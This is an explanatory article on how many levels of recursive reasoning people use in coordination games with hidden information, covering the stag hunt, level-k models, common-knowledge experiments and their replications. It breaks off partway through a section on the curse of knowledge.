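# How Many Levels of Recursive Reasoning People Use in Coordination Games with Hidden Information

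## Coordination games and two ways of counting levels

In a coordination game, people gain by making matching choices and lose when their choices do not match. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are playing one, and so are two friends who have lost each other in a crowd. These games get harder when one player has information that the other lacks, because a good choice then depends on what the partner knows, on what the partner thinks the first player knows, and so on. Reasoning about another person's reasoning, which may itself be about one's own, is called recursive reasoning. Economists and psychologists have been measuring how many levels of it people use for about thirty years. Their results can look inconsistent, partly because researchers do not all count the same thing.

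### The stag hunt

The usual example is the stag hunt. Two hunters who cannot communicate must each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting smaller animals, which either can catch alone. Suppose the safe choice is worth 5 whatever the partner does, and hunting the stag is worth 10 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise.

| | Partner joins | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
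| Join | 10 | 0 |
| Play safe | 5 | 5 |

If a player thinks the partner will join with probability *p*, joining pays 10*p* on average and playing safe pays 5, so joining is better when *p* is above one half. The threshold is the safe payoff divided by the joint payoff. With a safe payoff of 8, a player would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the partner will join.

This game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither hunter gains by switching alone. Either both hunters join, or both play safe and each earns half as much. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium a pair should expect, and trying to predict the partner's choice starts a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of Liz and Robert, a couple who have lost each other in a department store with four floors. Robert should search the second floor only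 if he is confident enough that Liz will search it. She will do so only if she is confident enough that he will, so each needs confidence in the other's confidence.

Hidden information makes the regress affect what players choose. Suppose the joint project is good on only four days in ten, and joining on a bad day earns nothing even if both players join. Ines learns each morning whether the day is good. Tom does not, and both know this. If Tom joins, he earns at most 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, which is less than 5, so he plays safe. Ines can work that out, so she plays safe too, even on a good day.

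Now suppose a friend tells Tom that today is a good day, and Ines doesn't know he was told. Both players now know everything about the project. But Tom expects Ines to play safe because she thinks he doesn't know it's a good day, so he plays safe too. Each gets 5 instead of 10 only because Ines doesn't know that Tom knows.

### Depth of knowledge

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, use a story about two hikers to distinguish different states of knowledge. Agnes and Bertram are climbing a mountain by different routes. They have agreed to sleep at the top unless the weather turns bad, in which case they will return to the hut at the base. Each carries half the camping equipment, so it matters a great deal that they end up in the same place. On the way up, both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither can tell whether the other has seen it.

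At this point each hiker has *private knowledge* of the storm, meaning that each knows about it but doesn't know whether the other does. Since both know, the storm is also *shared knowledge to depth 1*, which means only that everyone knows it. Bertram then texts Agnes about the storm and asks her to confirm, and he receives her confirmation. She now knows that he knows, because she has his message, and he knows that she knows, because he has her reply. Everyone knows that everyone knows, which is depth 2. For depth 3, Agnes would also have to know that her reply got through, and she can't know that unless Bertram confirms it.

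A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two hikers who stood side by side and watched the storm come in would immediately have common knowledge of it. No finite number of text messages would give them common knowledge, as the electronic mail game shows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version of this definition. K¹(A) means "every player knows A", K²(A) means "every player knows K¹(A)", and in general Kᵐ(A) means "every player knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A)". A fact A is common knowledge when Kᵐ(A) holds for every positive integer m. Each depth implies the ones below it, because nobody can know something false. If everyone knows that everyone knows about the storm, then everyone knows about the storm.

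Authors number these layers differently, so it is easy to be off by one when comparing studies. Here, "everybody knows" is depth 1, as it is for Bolander and colleagues. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, count embeddings, and treat knowing about the event itself as zero embeddings. Their "one embedding" is therefore depth 2 here, and the six-embedding questions in their studies are depth 7. Authors also define "private knowledge" differently. De Freitas and colleagues use it when both people know and neither knows that the other does, while Bolander and colleagues use it whenever at least one person in the group knows.

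### Level of reasoning

The other count comes from a game with no hidden information. Each player in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Since the average cannot exceed 100, no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 45 makes sense either, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

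Few people play it that way the first time. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game in classrooms with 15 to 18 players each and a prize of 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. She proposed that people start from 50, the average expected from random guesses, and take a few steps down from there, rather than starting from 100 and eliminating. Economists now call her account the *level-k model*. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the others, here a random guess averaging 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and makes the best response, the choice that pays most on average given what the player expects the others to do. Here that is two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. The level-k guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, if one ignores the small effect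 of a player's own guess on the average.

It is odd that the level-2 player believes everybody else is at exactly level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) changed this assumption in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. In their *cognitive hierarchy model*, a player at level k thinks the others are spread over levels 0 to k − 1, in the same relative proportions as in the actual population. The model takes these proportions from a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter, usually written τ, is the average number of steps. There are τ/k times as many players at level k as at level k − 1, so high levels quickly become rare.

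With τ = 1.5, for instance, there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player therefore expects 40 per cent of the others to average 50 and 60 per cent to guess 33. The overall average is then 40, so the player guesses two thirds of that, or 27. The same arithmetic gives 24 for level 3.

| Level | Guess, level-k model | Guess, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Share of players, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) |
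|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33% |
| 2 | 22 | 27 | 25% |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 13% |

The remaining 7 per cent or so are at level 4 or above. The two models differ more as the level rises. A very high-level player in the cognitive hierarchy model has nearly correct beliefs about the population, whereas one in the level-k model expects everyone else to be nearly as sophisticated and guesses far too low. Both models assume that each player believes the others reason less far. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) call this family "the leading model of bounded rationality in games". In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, they designed an experiment to look for behaviour that falls outside it, as when a player believes that the opponent can reason further than the player can.

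In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers try to guess which faces other readers will find prettiest, and he believed that some people carry such reasoning to the fourth or fifth degree and beyond. Nagel, however, found that only 6 to 10 per cent of players, depending on the version of the game, were at step 3 or higher. In her sessions with the two-thirds rule, 67 people made a first guess, and the average was 36.73. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and nobody chose 0. Camerer and colleagues then fitted their model to 60 other games, including matrix games and market-entry games, and got a median τ of 1.55, with half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. Textbooks have since given the answer as one to two steps.

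It has held up, at least for this game. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had 72 students at the University of Virginia play it in teams of two. Each student proposed a number and wrote a message to persuade the teammate to accept it. The proposals averaged 36.56, which is statistically indistinguishable from Nagel's result. Based on the messages, research assistants classed eleven students, or 15 per cent, as level 0. Researchers disagree about what level-0 players do and what others imagine they do.

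A low level in Nagel's data does not necessarily show limited reasoning ability, because a measured level reflects both how far a person can reason and how far that person expects others to reason. The winning guess was around 25, close to the level-2 guess. Someone who followed the whole argument down to 0 but doubted that the others had would therefore have done well to guess near 25 too.

### Why the two counts come apart

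Depth of knowledge describes a situation, including what each player has seen and what each has seen others see, while level of reasoning is the number of best-response steps a particular player takes. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, separates the two in a single game. Two generals exchange automatic messages about whether an enemy is weak, and the number of messages that arrive determines the depth of their shared knowledge. Each general also has a bound k, the maximum number of best-response steps that general can work out. This bound doesn't depend on the number of messages, so a general with a bound of 1 can receive fifty.

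The stag hunt shows how this affects choices, once we specify how level-0 players behave. Camerer and colleagues assume they choose at random. A level-1 player then expects their partner to join half the time, so they join whenever the safe payoff is below half the joint payoff, and every higher level does the same. With a safe payoff of 4 in place of 5, and τ = 1.5, the model predicts that 89 per cent of players join. At a safe payoff of exactly 5, the level-1 player is indifferent, so the random rule doesn't determine their choice. In a three-player version where everyone must join, two random partners both join with probability one quarter, so the safe payoff would have to be below 2.5 for a level-1 player to join.

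A different level-0 rule also uses the hidden information. A level-0 player joins after learning that the project is good and otherwise plays safe. Higher levels best-respond as in the level-k model. Suppose that a player who does not know whether the partner has the next piece of knowledge thinks there is a 30% chance that the partner has it. When the project is good, the players choose as follows.

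| Shared knowledge that the project is good | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| Depth 2 | join | safe | safe |
| Depth 3 | join | join | safe |
| Common knowledge | join | join | join |

At depth 1, Ines knows that the day is good and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Tom knows too. If she is at level 1, she expects him to act as a level-0 player and join only if he knows. Joining is then worth 3 to her on average, so she plays safe. At depth 2, she knows that he knows, so at level 1 she expects him to join and joins too.

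A level-2 Ines in the same position, with the same information, assumes Tom is a level-1 player, who joins only if he knows that *she* knows. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he does, so she plays safe. At depth 3 she would be sure that he would join, so she would join too. A level-3 Ines would still play safe at depth 3, because she assumes Tom is a level-2 player, who needs one more layer of knowledge to join.

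In general, a level-k player joins once the shared knowledge reaches depth k + 1. Each row of the table holds the information fixed and each column holds the level of reasoning fixed, and the choice can change along either. More reasoning can earn players less. At depth 2, two level-1 players join and earn 10 each, while two level-2 players don't join and earn 5 each. Under common knowledge, the deepest state, a player needs only one step of reasoning to join. The depth at which each level joins depends on the level-0 rule. If level-0 players joined regardless of what they knew, each level would need one depth less.

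This makes it hard to infer a player's level from a choice. A player who joins at depth 2 may be taking only one step of reasoning, or may be treating depth 2 as common knowledge. A player who plays safe there could be at level 2 or any higher level. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), one subject picked a strategy that is the best response both for a level-1 player, who expects every strategy to be equally likely, and for a level-2 player. The experimenters could place this subject at level 2 only because they had also asked what the subject expected the partner to do, and the subject had put all the probability on a single strategy.

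## Games in which players are told who knows what

Experimenters can test how much depth of knowledge matters by telling players how deep it goes and then seeing whether they join. Because they tell each player what the partner knows, they don't have to guess what the player has worked out.

### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, paired people online as a butcher and a baker in an imaginary market and paid them according to their choices. The baker can make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depends on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher also chooses between a safe product and hot dogs, which are worth making only on days when their price is high. This is a stag hunt in which the price determines whether cooperation can earn more than the safe products.

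They varied how news of a high price reached the two players. Steven Pinker, one of the experimenters, described the conditions in a 2016 talk, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives them from the baker's side:

- Private knowledge: a messenger tells the baker the price, and does not tell the butcher.
- Secondary knowledge: the messenger tells both of them, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker knows.
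- Tertiary knowledge: the messenger tells the butcher the price and adds that he will tell the baker too. He doesn't tell the butcher that the baker will hear about this conversation.
- Common knowledge: a loudspeaker announces the price to the whole market.

In the middle two conditions, the baker knows one layer more than the butcher. With tertiary knowledge, the baker knows that the butcher knows that the baker knows, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker knows that the butcher knows. By the strict definition, the pair has shared knowledge only to depth 2. But the baker's choice depends on the baker's own layers, so with private, secondary and tertiary knowledge the baker is in the same position as Ines at depths 1, 2 and 3. Thomas and colleagues told players these layers outright. In the Canteen Dilemma, which Bolander and colleagues ran with 802 people, players have to work them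 out.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*, Thomas said that about 15 per cent of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50 per cent when they had shared knowledge, and 85 per cent when they had common knowledge. Pinker's figures in the talk were about 10 per cent, just under half, and about 90 per cent. Both gave a single figure for the two shared-knowledge conditions.

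Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* describes four experiments with 1,033 people in total and varying costs and payoffs. Thomas said that about 15 per cent of people joined under private knowledge, even when the experimenters changed the payoffs or the number of players. One would expect these changes to matter least in that condition. A baker who thinks the butcher hasn't heard the price has little reason to make buns, however much they would earn if the butcher made hot dogs. Payoffs should matter more when people are about evenly split, as they were under shared knowledge, but Thomas's remark doesn't cover that case.

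### A smaller effect in the replication

Peters and colleagues repeated the study in 2019 with 247 new participants, after excluding another 345. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the replication as successful in its atlas of replications, under the entry *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*.

| What the player knows | Thomas's summary | Pinker's summary | Replication |
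|---|---|---|---|
| The price is high (private) | about 15% | about 10% | 39% |
| The partner knows too (secondary) | about 50% | just under 50% | 43% |
| The partner knows that the player knows (tertiary) | about 50% | just under 50% | 55% |
| Everyone heard the loudspeaker (common) | 85% | about 90% | 70% |

The atlas calls the first three conditions levels 1, 2 and 3. These levels describe how much information the experimenters gave participants and are unrelated to the types in the level-k model. A participant in the "level 3" condition may well be a level-0 player who makes hot dog buns only because the price is high.

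The share joining rises at every step, as expected, but the total rise is 31 percentage points, compared with 70 in Thomas's figures. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.24, whereas Thomas's rounded shares would give about 0.5 if the four groups were of equal size. The results differ mainly because so many people joined with private knowledge.

Careless answers might explain some of this. People who click at random join half the time, so random answers pull every share towards 50 per cent, and both ends of the replication's range did move that way. But going from 15 to 39 per cent would take about two thirds of the sample choosing at random, and going from 85 to 70 would take more than 40 per cent. This seems unlikely, because the replicators had already excluded more than half of the participants. Some participants may have assumed that the butcher had heard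 the price as well, since the messenger had no obvious reason to keep it from him.

In both studies, some participants didn't join even with the loudspeaker. In an online experiment the loudspeaker is only a description on a screen, and participants have to trust that their partners have read and understood it too. Economists worry about this even in a laboratory. *Best practices in replication*, a case study of coordination games, argues that an experimenter can't create true common knowledge but can approximate it, for example by reading the instructions aloud. Replicators lost this approximation when they had people read the instructions silently on their own screens.

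### Which choices paid

In the middle conditions the two players know different things, so it is possible to check who did well by joining. A baker with secondary knowledge faces a butcher who has heard the price but doesn't know that the baker has heard it too. That butcher is in roughly the same position as a baker with private knowledge, and only about 15 per cent of those bakers join. If butchers join at the same rate, and the payoffs are the 10 and 5 of the earlier stag hunt, a baker with secondary knowledge earns 1.5 on average by joining and 5 by playing safe.

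A baker with tertiary knowledge faces a butcher with secondary knowledge, who joins about half the time, so joining and the safe choice earn the same. Joining is clearly better only after the loudspeaker announcement, when it earns 8.5. Using the replication's shares, joining earns 3.9, 4.3 and 7.0 in the same three conditions, so there too it beats the 5 from the safe choice only under common knowledge.

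About half of Thomas's participants with secondary knowledge made a choice that would lose money on average at these payoffs. A level-1 player makes this mistake, as the level-1 Ines did at depth 2, while a level-2 player would have stayed with dinner rolls. This fits the low levels of reasoning Nagel found in the number game, though a baker who was just optimistic would have made the same choice.

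### Advice in a weak-link game

In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) did not find that common knowledge does best, although they had expected it to. Common knowledge should do best if each extra layer of knowledge makes people more willing to join.

They used a weak-link game, which is a stag hunt with more than two choices. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. The lowest number in the group determines what the group produces, and any effort above it is wasted. Devetag and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that can't leave until fuelling, security checks, luggage and boarding are all finished, so that it doesn't help for the fuelling crew to be early. In their version there were two players. A player who chose *x* when the lower of the two numbers was *m* earned

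6 + *m* − (*x* − *m*)

in euros, if the computer drew that round for payment. Two players who both choose 7 earn 13 each, and two who both choose 1 earn 7 each. A player who chooses 7 against a 1 earns only 1. Whatever the partner picks, the best reply is to pick the same number, so the game has seven equilibria, of which 7 is the best for both and 1 is the safest. Choosing one number higher costs 1, and it brings in 2 if the partner has gone at least that high. It is therefore worth doing when the chance of that is above one half.

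Everyone in this game had the payoff table on paper, and the experimenter read the rules aloud. The hidden information was about a suggestion to pick 7 because both players would then earn the maximum.

Ninety students at Luiss Guido Carli university in Rome played thirteen rounds, with a new random partner each time. After each round they saw their own number, the lower number and what they had earned. The first three rounds were the same for everyone, so that people would understand the game before they got any advice. Before round 4 the experimenters asked them to forecast the average number that everyone in the room would choose, and to forecast the average forecast, and they paid for accuracy. They then ran the remaining ten rounds in one of four ways:

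- In the control group, nobody got any advice.
- In the second group, the suggestion appeared on each person's screen in every round, and nothing indicated that anyone else had seen it.
- In the message group, it appeared in every round and each person had to click to send it to the partner. The partner's copy then arrived, each person clicked to confirm having read it, and finally each learned that the partner had received the message.
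- In the last group, the experimenter read the suggestion aloud, once, before round 4.

The message group seems to have depth 3, because each player learns from the last notification that the partner has received the message, and hence that the partner knows that the player knows. Devetag and colleagues call this group "mutual knowledge of level 2", which would be depth 2 here.

| Group | People | Average forecast for round 4 | Average choice in round 4 | Pairs who both chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
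|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 16 | 4.57 | 5.13 | 13.8% |
| Advice on own screen | 30 | 5.47 | 5.73 | 27.3% |
| Advice with messages | 26 | 6.18 | 6.58 | 52% |
| Advice read aloud | 18 | 5.88 | 5.83 | 28.8% |

Any advice was better than none. Reading it aloud worked no better than showing it privately on each person's screen, and exchanging messages worked much better than either. Statistical tests found a significant difference between every pair of groups except the two that received advice aloud or on screen. These tests count ten choices by one person as if ten people had made them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

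The message group saw the advice in every round, whereas the last group heard it read aloud only once. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in round 4 about 80 per cent of the message group already chose 7, compared with about 60 per cent of the last group. But with 26 and 18 people in the two groups, that difference on its own could easily be chance.

Devetag and colleagues think the messages did more than add a layer of knowledge. A player who receives the suggestion from the partner may take it as a kind of promise, and the sender may feel bound by it. This is plausible even though everyone had to click "send" to continue. If it is right, the message group doesn't measure the effect of depth.

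Another problem is that people who saw the advice only on their own screen still forecast higher numbers than the control group did, though they had no information about what others had seen. Devetag and colleagues infer that these participants believed, reasonably and correctly, that the others in the room had received the same advice. A condition designed to stop at depth 1 may therefore have seemed to them much like advice that everyone knew about, which would make the gap between "private" and "public" advice small.

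Earlier experiments reviewed by Devetag and colleagues don't settle how much reading advice aloud helps. Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher had large groups play a weak-link game with advice from previous players. Groups ended up at the worst equilibrium when everyone got the advice in writing and knew that everyone else had it, but they reached the best one when the experimenters also read it aloud. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit then tried a recommendation from the experimenter in groups of five whose members changed every round. Neither the written nor the spoken version got people to the best equilibrium.

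### Networks with programmed partners

In both of these designs, a player who doubts the partner's reasoning has a good reason to play safe, and experimenters can't easily tell this caution from a failure to follow the layers. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues (2018), in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks*, replaced the partners with programs that always followed the same theory. They recruited 165 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and grouped each person with four programs.

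Each player could stay out and earn 50 units for certain, or take part in a group project and earn either 150 or nothing. A player with a low threshold earned 150 if at least one other player took part, and a player with a high threshold needed at least three others. Players were linked in a circle, a star or a clique, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Some participants saw the whole diagram with everybody's threshold, and others saw only their own links and their neighbours' thresholds. Some could also send their neighbours one of two ready-made messages, saying that they would or would not take part.

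The clique is a good test of knowledge about knowledge, because each player sees the thresholds of all four others whether shown the whole diagram or only their own links. The whole diagram adds only that the others are also linked to each other, and so can see one another's thresholds. In the theory, which is based on Michael Chwe's work, this makes a big difference. The programs in a clique all took part when they had the whole diagram. When they had only their own links, programs with a high threshold stayed out, and those with a low threshold took part only if at least one neighbour also had a low threshold.

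People took part more often than the theory predicts, mostly when they could see more of the network. Messages brought them closer to the predictions, sometimes by making fewer people take part, since the programs sent truthful messages and some of these were refusals. Without messages, groups in a clique did worse than groups in the other networks when the participant's threshold was high, even though a clique gives people the most knowledge about each other.

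The excess participation needn't be a mistake. In Chwe's model a player takes part only when sure that enough others will. In the experiment, 150 is three times 50, so taking part earns more on average than staying out whenever the chance of success is above one third. A person who thought it fairly likely that the others would join therefore did well to take part, even without being able to prove that they would.

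The programs also left room for doubt about partners, because Korkmaz and colleagues did not tell participants that they were playing with programs. The programs kept human quirks out of the partners' behaviour, which makes the data cleaner, but participants could still wonder whether their partners would be careless, timid or confused. They also got no feedback between the 22 or 32 rounds, so they couldn't learn what rule their partners were following. The experimenters would have had to describe the rule to remove the doubt.

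### What a rise in joining shows

In the level-k model, the increase in joining from one condition of the butcher and baker game to the next is the share of players at the corresponding level. Under the level-0 rule from the table of depths and levels, players at each level need one more layer of knowledge to join than players at the level below, and players at level 3 or above join only after the loudspeaker announcement.

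| | Thomas's summary | Replication | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| Level 1 | 35% | 4% | 33% |
| Level 2 | about 0% | 12% | 25% |
| Level 3 or higher | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| Does not join even after the loudspeaker | 15% | 30% | 0% |

Neither experiment's results look much like those of the number game. Thomas's figures imply a plausible number of level-1 players, almost no one at level 2, and many at level 3 or above. The replication's figures imply hardly any level-1 players. The model also doesn't explain why 15 or 30 per cent played safe after everyone had heard the announcement, unless they doubted that their partner would act on it. It would be odd for people to reason this differently in two runs of the same game, so the increases probably don't measure levels.

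The replication is also too small to show separate steps. With about 62 people in each condition, a difference between two neighbouring conditions has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The three increases of 4, 12 and 15 points are all less than twice that, though the full difference of 31 points between private and common knowledge is well beyond chance. Each person took part in only one condition, so the results can't show whether individuals switch from the safe option to joining at a particular depth. If half of a group joined, half of its members might have a firm rule for joining, or every member might be wavering.

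A second possible explanation, which doesn't require levels of reasoning, is that people have a rough sense of how likely the partner is to join, and each further sign that the partner is informed raises it. Because people differ in how sure they need to be, the share who join goes up gradually. The forecasts in the weak-link game fit this explanation, since groups that expected higher numbers also chose higher numbers. So does work on a related game in which a group must collect a minimum total of contributions before anyone benefits. In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) found in several online experiments with adults that making the minimum common knowledge increased contributions. In *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, Deutchman (2023) attributes the increase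 to people becoming more certain that others would contribute.

A third reading is that people don't reason about the partner's knowledge at all. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without considering what other corals know. De Freitas and colleagues, including Pinker, point out that a loudspeaker could similarly trigger people's urge to coordinate directly, and they say that the earlier studies, including the butcher and baker game, don't rule this out. Such a trigger would produce the same jump in joining that led Thomas and colleagues to conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that licenses them to coordinate.

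The three readings predict different behavior below common knowledge. If only publicity matters, a baker who knows that the butcher has heard the price should behave like a baker who knows nothing about the butcher, because neither has seen a public event. If people use even the first layer, the baker who knows the butcher has heard should join more often. In Thomas's figures the gap is about 35 points, which is hard to explain without some reasoning about the partner's knowledge. In the replication it is 4 points, which chance could easily produce. Neither study shows a clear difference between secondary and tertiary knowledge.

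## How people recognise common knowledge and misjudge a partner's knowledge

People join more often after a public announcement, but their choices don't show what they think when they hear it. Nobody can think through the infinitely many layers of common knowledge, so people must be using some shortcut.

### Counting layers or noticing that something is public

People might recognise common knowledge by counting levels of knowledge. Sally knows about a car crash, she knows that Edward knows, she knows that he knows that she knows, and after a few rounds she adds something like "and so on". De Freitas and colleagues point out that people reason this way whenever they persuade someone, catch a liar or follow the plot of a novel. But sentences with more than two or three such embeddings are very hard to follow, so people who could only count levels would not get past the first few.

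The other possibility is that people notice that an event is out in the open, and work out particular layers only when they need them. This can work because common knowledge also has a finite definition, which refers to itself. If *x* is the event and *n* is the name of the whole statement, the definition is:

*n*: Ed and Sally know *x*, and Ed and Sally know *n*.

Suppose that *n* is true. By its first half, both people know *x*, which is depth 1. By its second half, both know *n*. Since *n* includes the claim that both know *x*, both know that both know *x*, which is depth 2. Depth 2 follows from *n*, so both can work it out too, which gives depth 3. The same step works at every depth.

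In practice, an event is common knowledge when it is publicly salient, meaning that people can see it and can see that the others see it. Even a striking event can remain private knowledge, as when the residents of an apartment building all watch an act of vandalism through cracks in their drapes.

A public event justifies a belief at any depth, but no finite number of layers of belief adds up to common knowledge, just as no number of text messages was enough for the two hikers.

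Philosophers have usually concluded from such cases that common knowledge must consist of infinitely many layers. Jennifer Nagel (not the Nagel who ran the number game) disagrees in *Common knowledge and its limits* (2024), partly because talking with friends feels effortless, whereas even a few layers of reasoning about minds should be tiring. In her view, people in conversation gain joint knowledge through signals such as eye contact, without building it up from what each person knows alone.

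She also discusses Harvey Lederman's argument that people with imperfect senses can't have infinitely many layers of knowledge about what each other knows. Suppose two people, Alice and Bob, are looking at a wall 100 centimetres high, and each can judge height only to within 2 centimetres. Alice knows that the wall is at least 98 centimetres high. For all she knows it is exactly 98, in which case Bob would know only that it is at least 96. So she knows that he knows it is at least 96, and that he knows that she knows it is at least 94. Each further layer lowers the minimum by 2 centimetres, so it reaches zero at the fiftieth layer. The self-referential definition has the same problem because it implies all of those layers.

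De Freitas and colleagues use a looser standard that counts credible belief as knowledge. "Everyone knows" becomes "everyone thinks it likely enough", and the same change applies at every further level. This standard suits the stag hunt, where a player never needs to be certain that the partner will join.

### Edward, Sally and the car crash

De Freitas and colleagues think people judge shared knowledge both by counting its layers (she knows that he knows, and so on) and by recognising public events, and they tested this in two studies. If people could only count layers, they should become less confident with each added layer, however the characters learned of the event. If they can also recognise public events, they should stay confident at any depth after a public event and doubt the deeper layers otherwise.

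Study 1 had 60 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, after nine exclusions. They read three short stories, about a car crash, a confrontation on a train and an office worker's complaint about a colleague's ringtone. Each story came in three versions, and each participant read one story in each version. In the train story, Edward watches a man insult another passenger, and the versions differ as follows:

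- Asymmetrical information: Sally glances at Edward and sees him watching, but he doesn't notice her.
- Reciprocal information: he notices her glance out of the corner of his eye and pretends he hasn't.
- Public information: the confrontation happens in full view of both of them.

In the asymmetrical version, Edward has no reason to think that Sally knows what he saw. In the reciprocal version, he has reason to think she knows, but no reason to infer any further levels of knowledge. He can infer any number of levels only in the public version.

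Participants then rated, on a slider from 1 to 100, how certain they were that Edward was thinking each of four thoughts, which had zero, two, four and six embeddings. The thought with zero embeddings was that the event had happened. In the car crash story, the thought with two embeddings was "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash." The experimenters tried to make the long thoughts readable by splitting them into separate sentences and varying the verbs, and they left the story on the screen.

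After a public event, average confidence was 87.7 per cent for the event itself and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 per cent for two, four and six embeddings. Confidence dropped at the first step and very little after that. If each further pair of embeddings had lowered confidence by the same proportion as the first pair, it would have fallen to about 66 and then 58 per cent. The small later drops are hard to reconcile with people working through the layers one by one. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because each participant rated all four thoughts about the same story and may have carried an answer over from one to the next.

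The fifth thought had 18 embeddings, too many for anyone to follow, so instead of asking for a rating, the experimenters asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. All three commentators find the sentence difficult to think about. Art is still sure that Edward and Sally both know that they both know, however many more clauses one adds. Bart is sure that they don't, and Hart thinks there is no way to tell. After a public event, 63.3 per cent of participants chose Art and 13.3 per cent chose Bart, which leaves about 23 per cent for Hart.

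Study 2 used cartoon videos, in case people find recursive sentences harder to understand than the states of mind they describe. In the videos, Edward and Sally are now security guards in a library, and a student spills coffee. All 57 participants, recruited on the online platform Prolific, watched four videos.

| Information | What happens | Embeddings that Edward has grounds for |
|---|---|---|
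| Private | Each guard sees the spill, and neither can see the other | 0 |
| Reciprocal | Each also spots the other looking at the spill, without noticing that the other has done the same | 1 |
| Doubly reciprocal | Each later watches security footage of the other spotting them | 2 |
| Public | Both stand in the open and see each other see the spill | No limit |

No thought on the list had exactly one embedding, so the correct ratings for the private and reciprocal videos are identical and the study can't show whether people distinguish them. De Freitas and colleagues admit in a footnote that De Freitas and Pinker had assumed asymmetrical information justifies two embeddings, the kind of mistake they were studying, until Huang noticed the error.

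After the public video, people were almost as confident about statements with two, four and six embeddings as about the spill itself. The answers about the commentators were clearer than in Study 1.

| | Information | Share agreeing with Art |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Asymmetrical | 23.3% |
| Study 1 | Public | 63.3% |
| Study 2 | Private | 17.5% |
| Study 2 | Public | 89.5% |

The question spells out Art's position, including the words "and so on", so it measures whether people accept the inference once they see it. They might not make it unprompted.

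### Two errors

De Freitas and colleagues expected people to make two kinds of error. In *recursion collapse*, people lose track of embedded states of knowledge, so that "she knows that he knows that she knows" gets simplified. In *recursion extrapolation*, they treat private knowledge, or a few layers of shared knowledge, as common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues describe a similar error, which they call the "curse of shared knowledge".

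In a stag hunt, the two errors would push players in opposite directions. Someone at depth 3 who loses track may play safe because they no longer realise that their partner is informed. Someone at depth 2 who extrapolates may join as if a loudspeaker had announced the news. Extrapolating can be reasonable. A child who learns a new word from a parent assumes that other English speakers know it too, and is nearly always right, although only the family might use the word.

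The evidence for extrapolation is stronger than the evidence for collapse. In the private video, neither guard knows that the other saw the spill, so every thought with an embedding should get a rating near the bottom of the scale. The average ratings were between 30.2 and 35.5 per cent. People may have avoided the ends of the slider, which would explain some of this. But in Study 1 they gave 87.7 to an event that Edward had plainly witnessed, about 12 points from the top, and the same distance from the bottom would have put the ratings near 12.

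Collapse should make confidence fall with depth even where it ought to stay constant. De Freitas and colleagues compared the average ratings with the answers of an ideal observer, who makes neither error, and with a steady decline over depth. In Study 1, the ideal pattern alone accounted for 37.4 per cent of the variation between averages and the steady decline alone for 4.9 per cent. Much of the rest was shared by the two patterns. In Study 2, the figures were 39.3 and 0.18 per cent, and the steady decline was not statistically significant across participants. People may lose track less often when they watch a scene than when they read about it, or the effect may simply be small.

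Participants in these studies made judgements about fictional characters, without having a partner or choosing between joining and playing safe themselves. The loudspeaker experiments recorded choices but not beliefs about deep layers of knowledge. Together, the two sets of experiments make it plausible that people join after an announcement because they infer that everyone knows that everyone knows, but no participant in either set gave both a belief and a choice.

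### The curse of knowledge

Extrapolation resembles an older finding. The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others know about it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, described it with a formula for a well-informed person who is predicting what a less informed person will estimate:

prediction = *w* × (own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (the other person's actual estimate)

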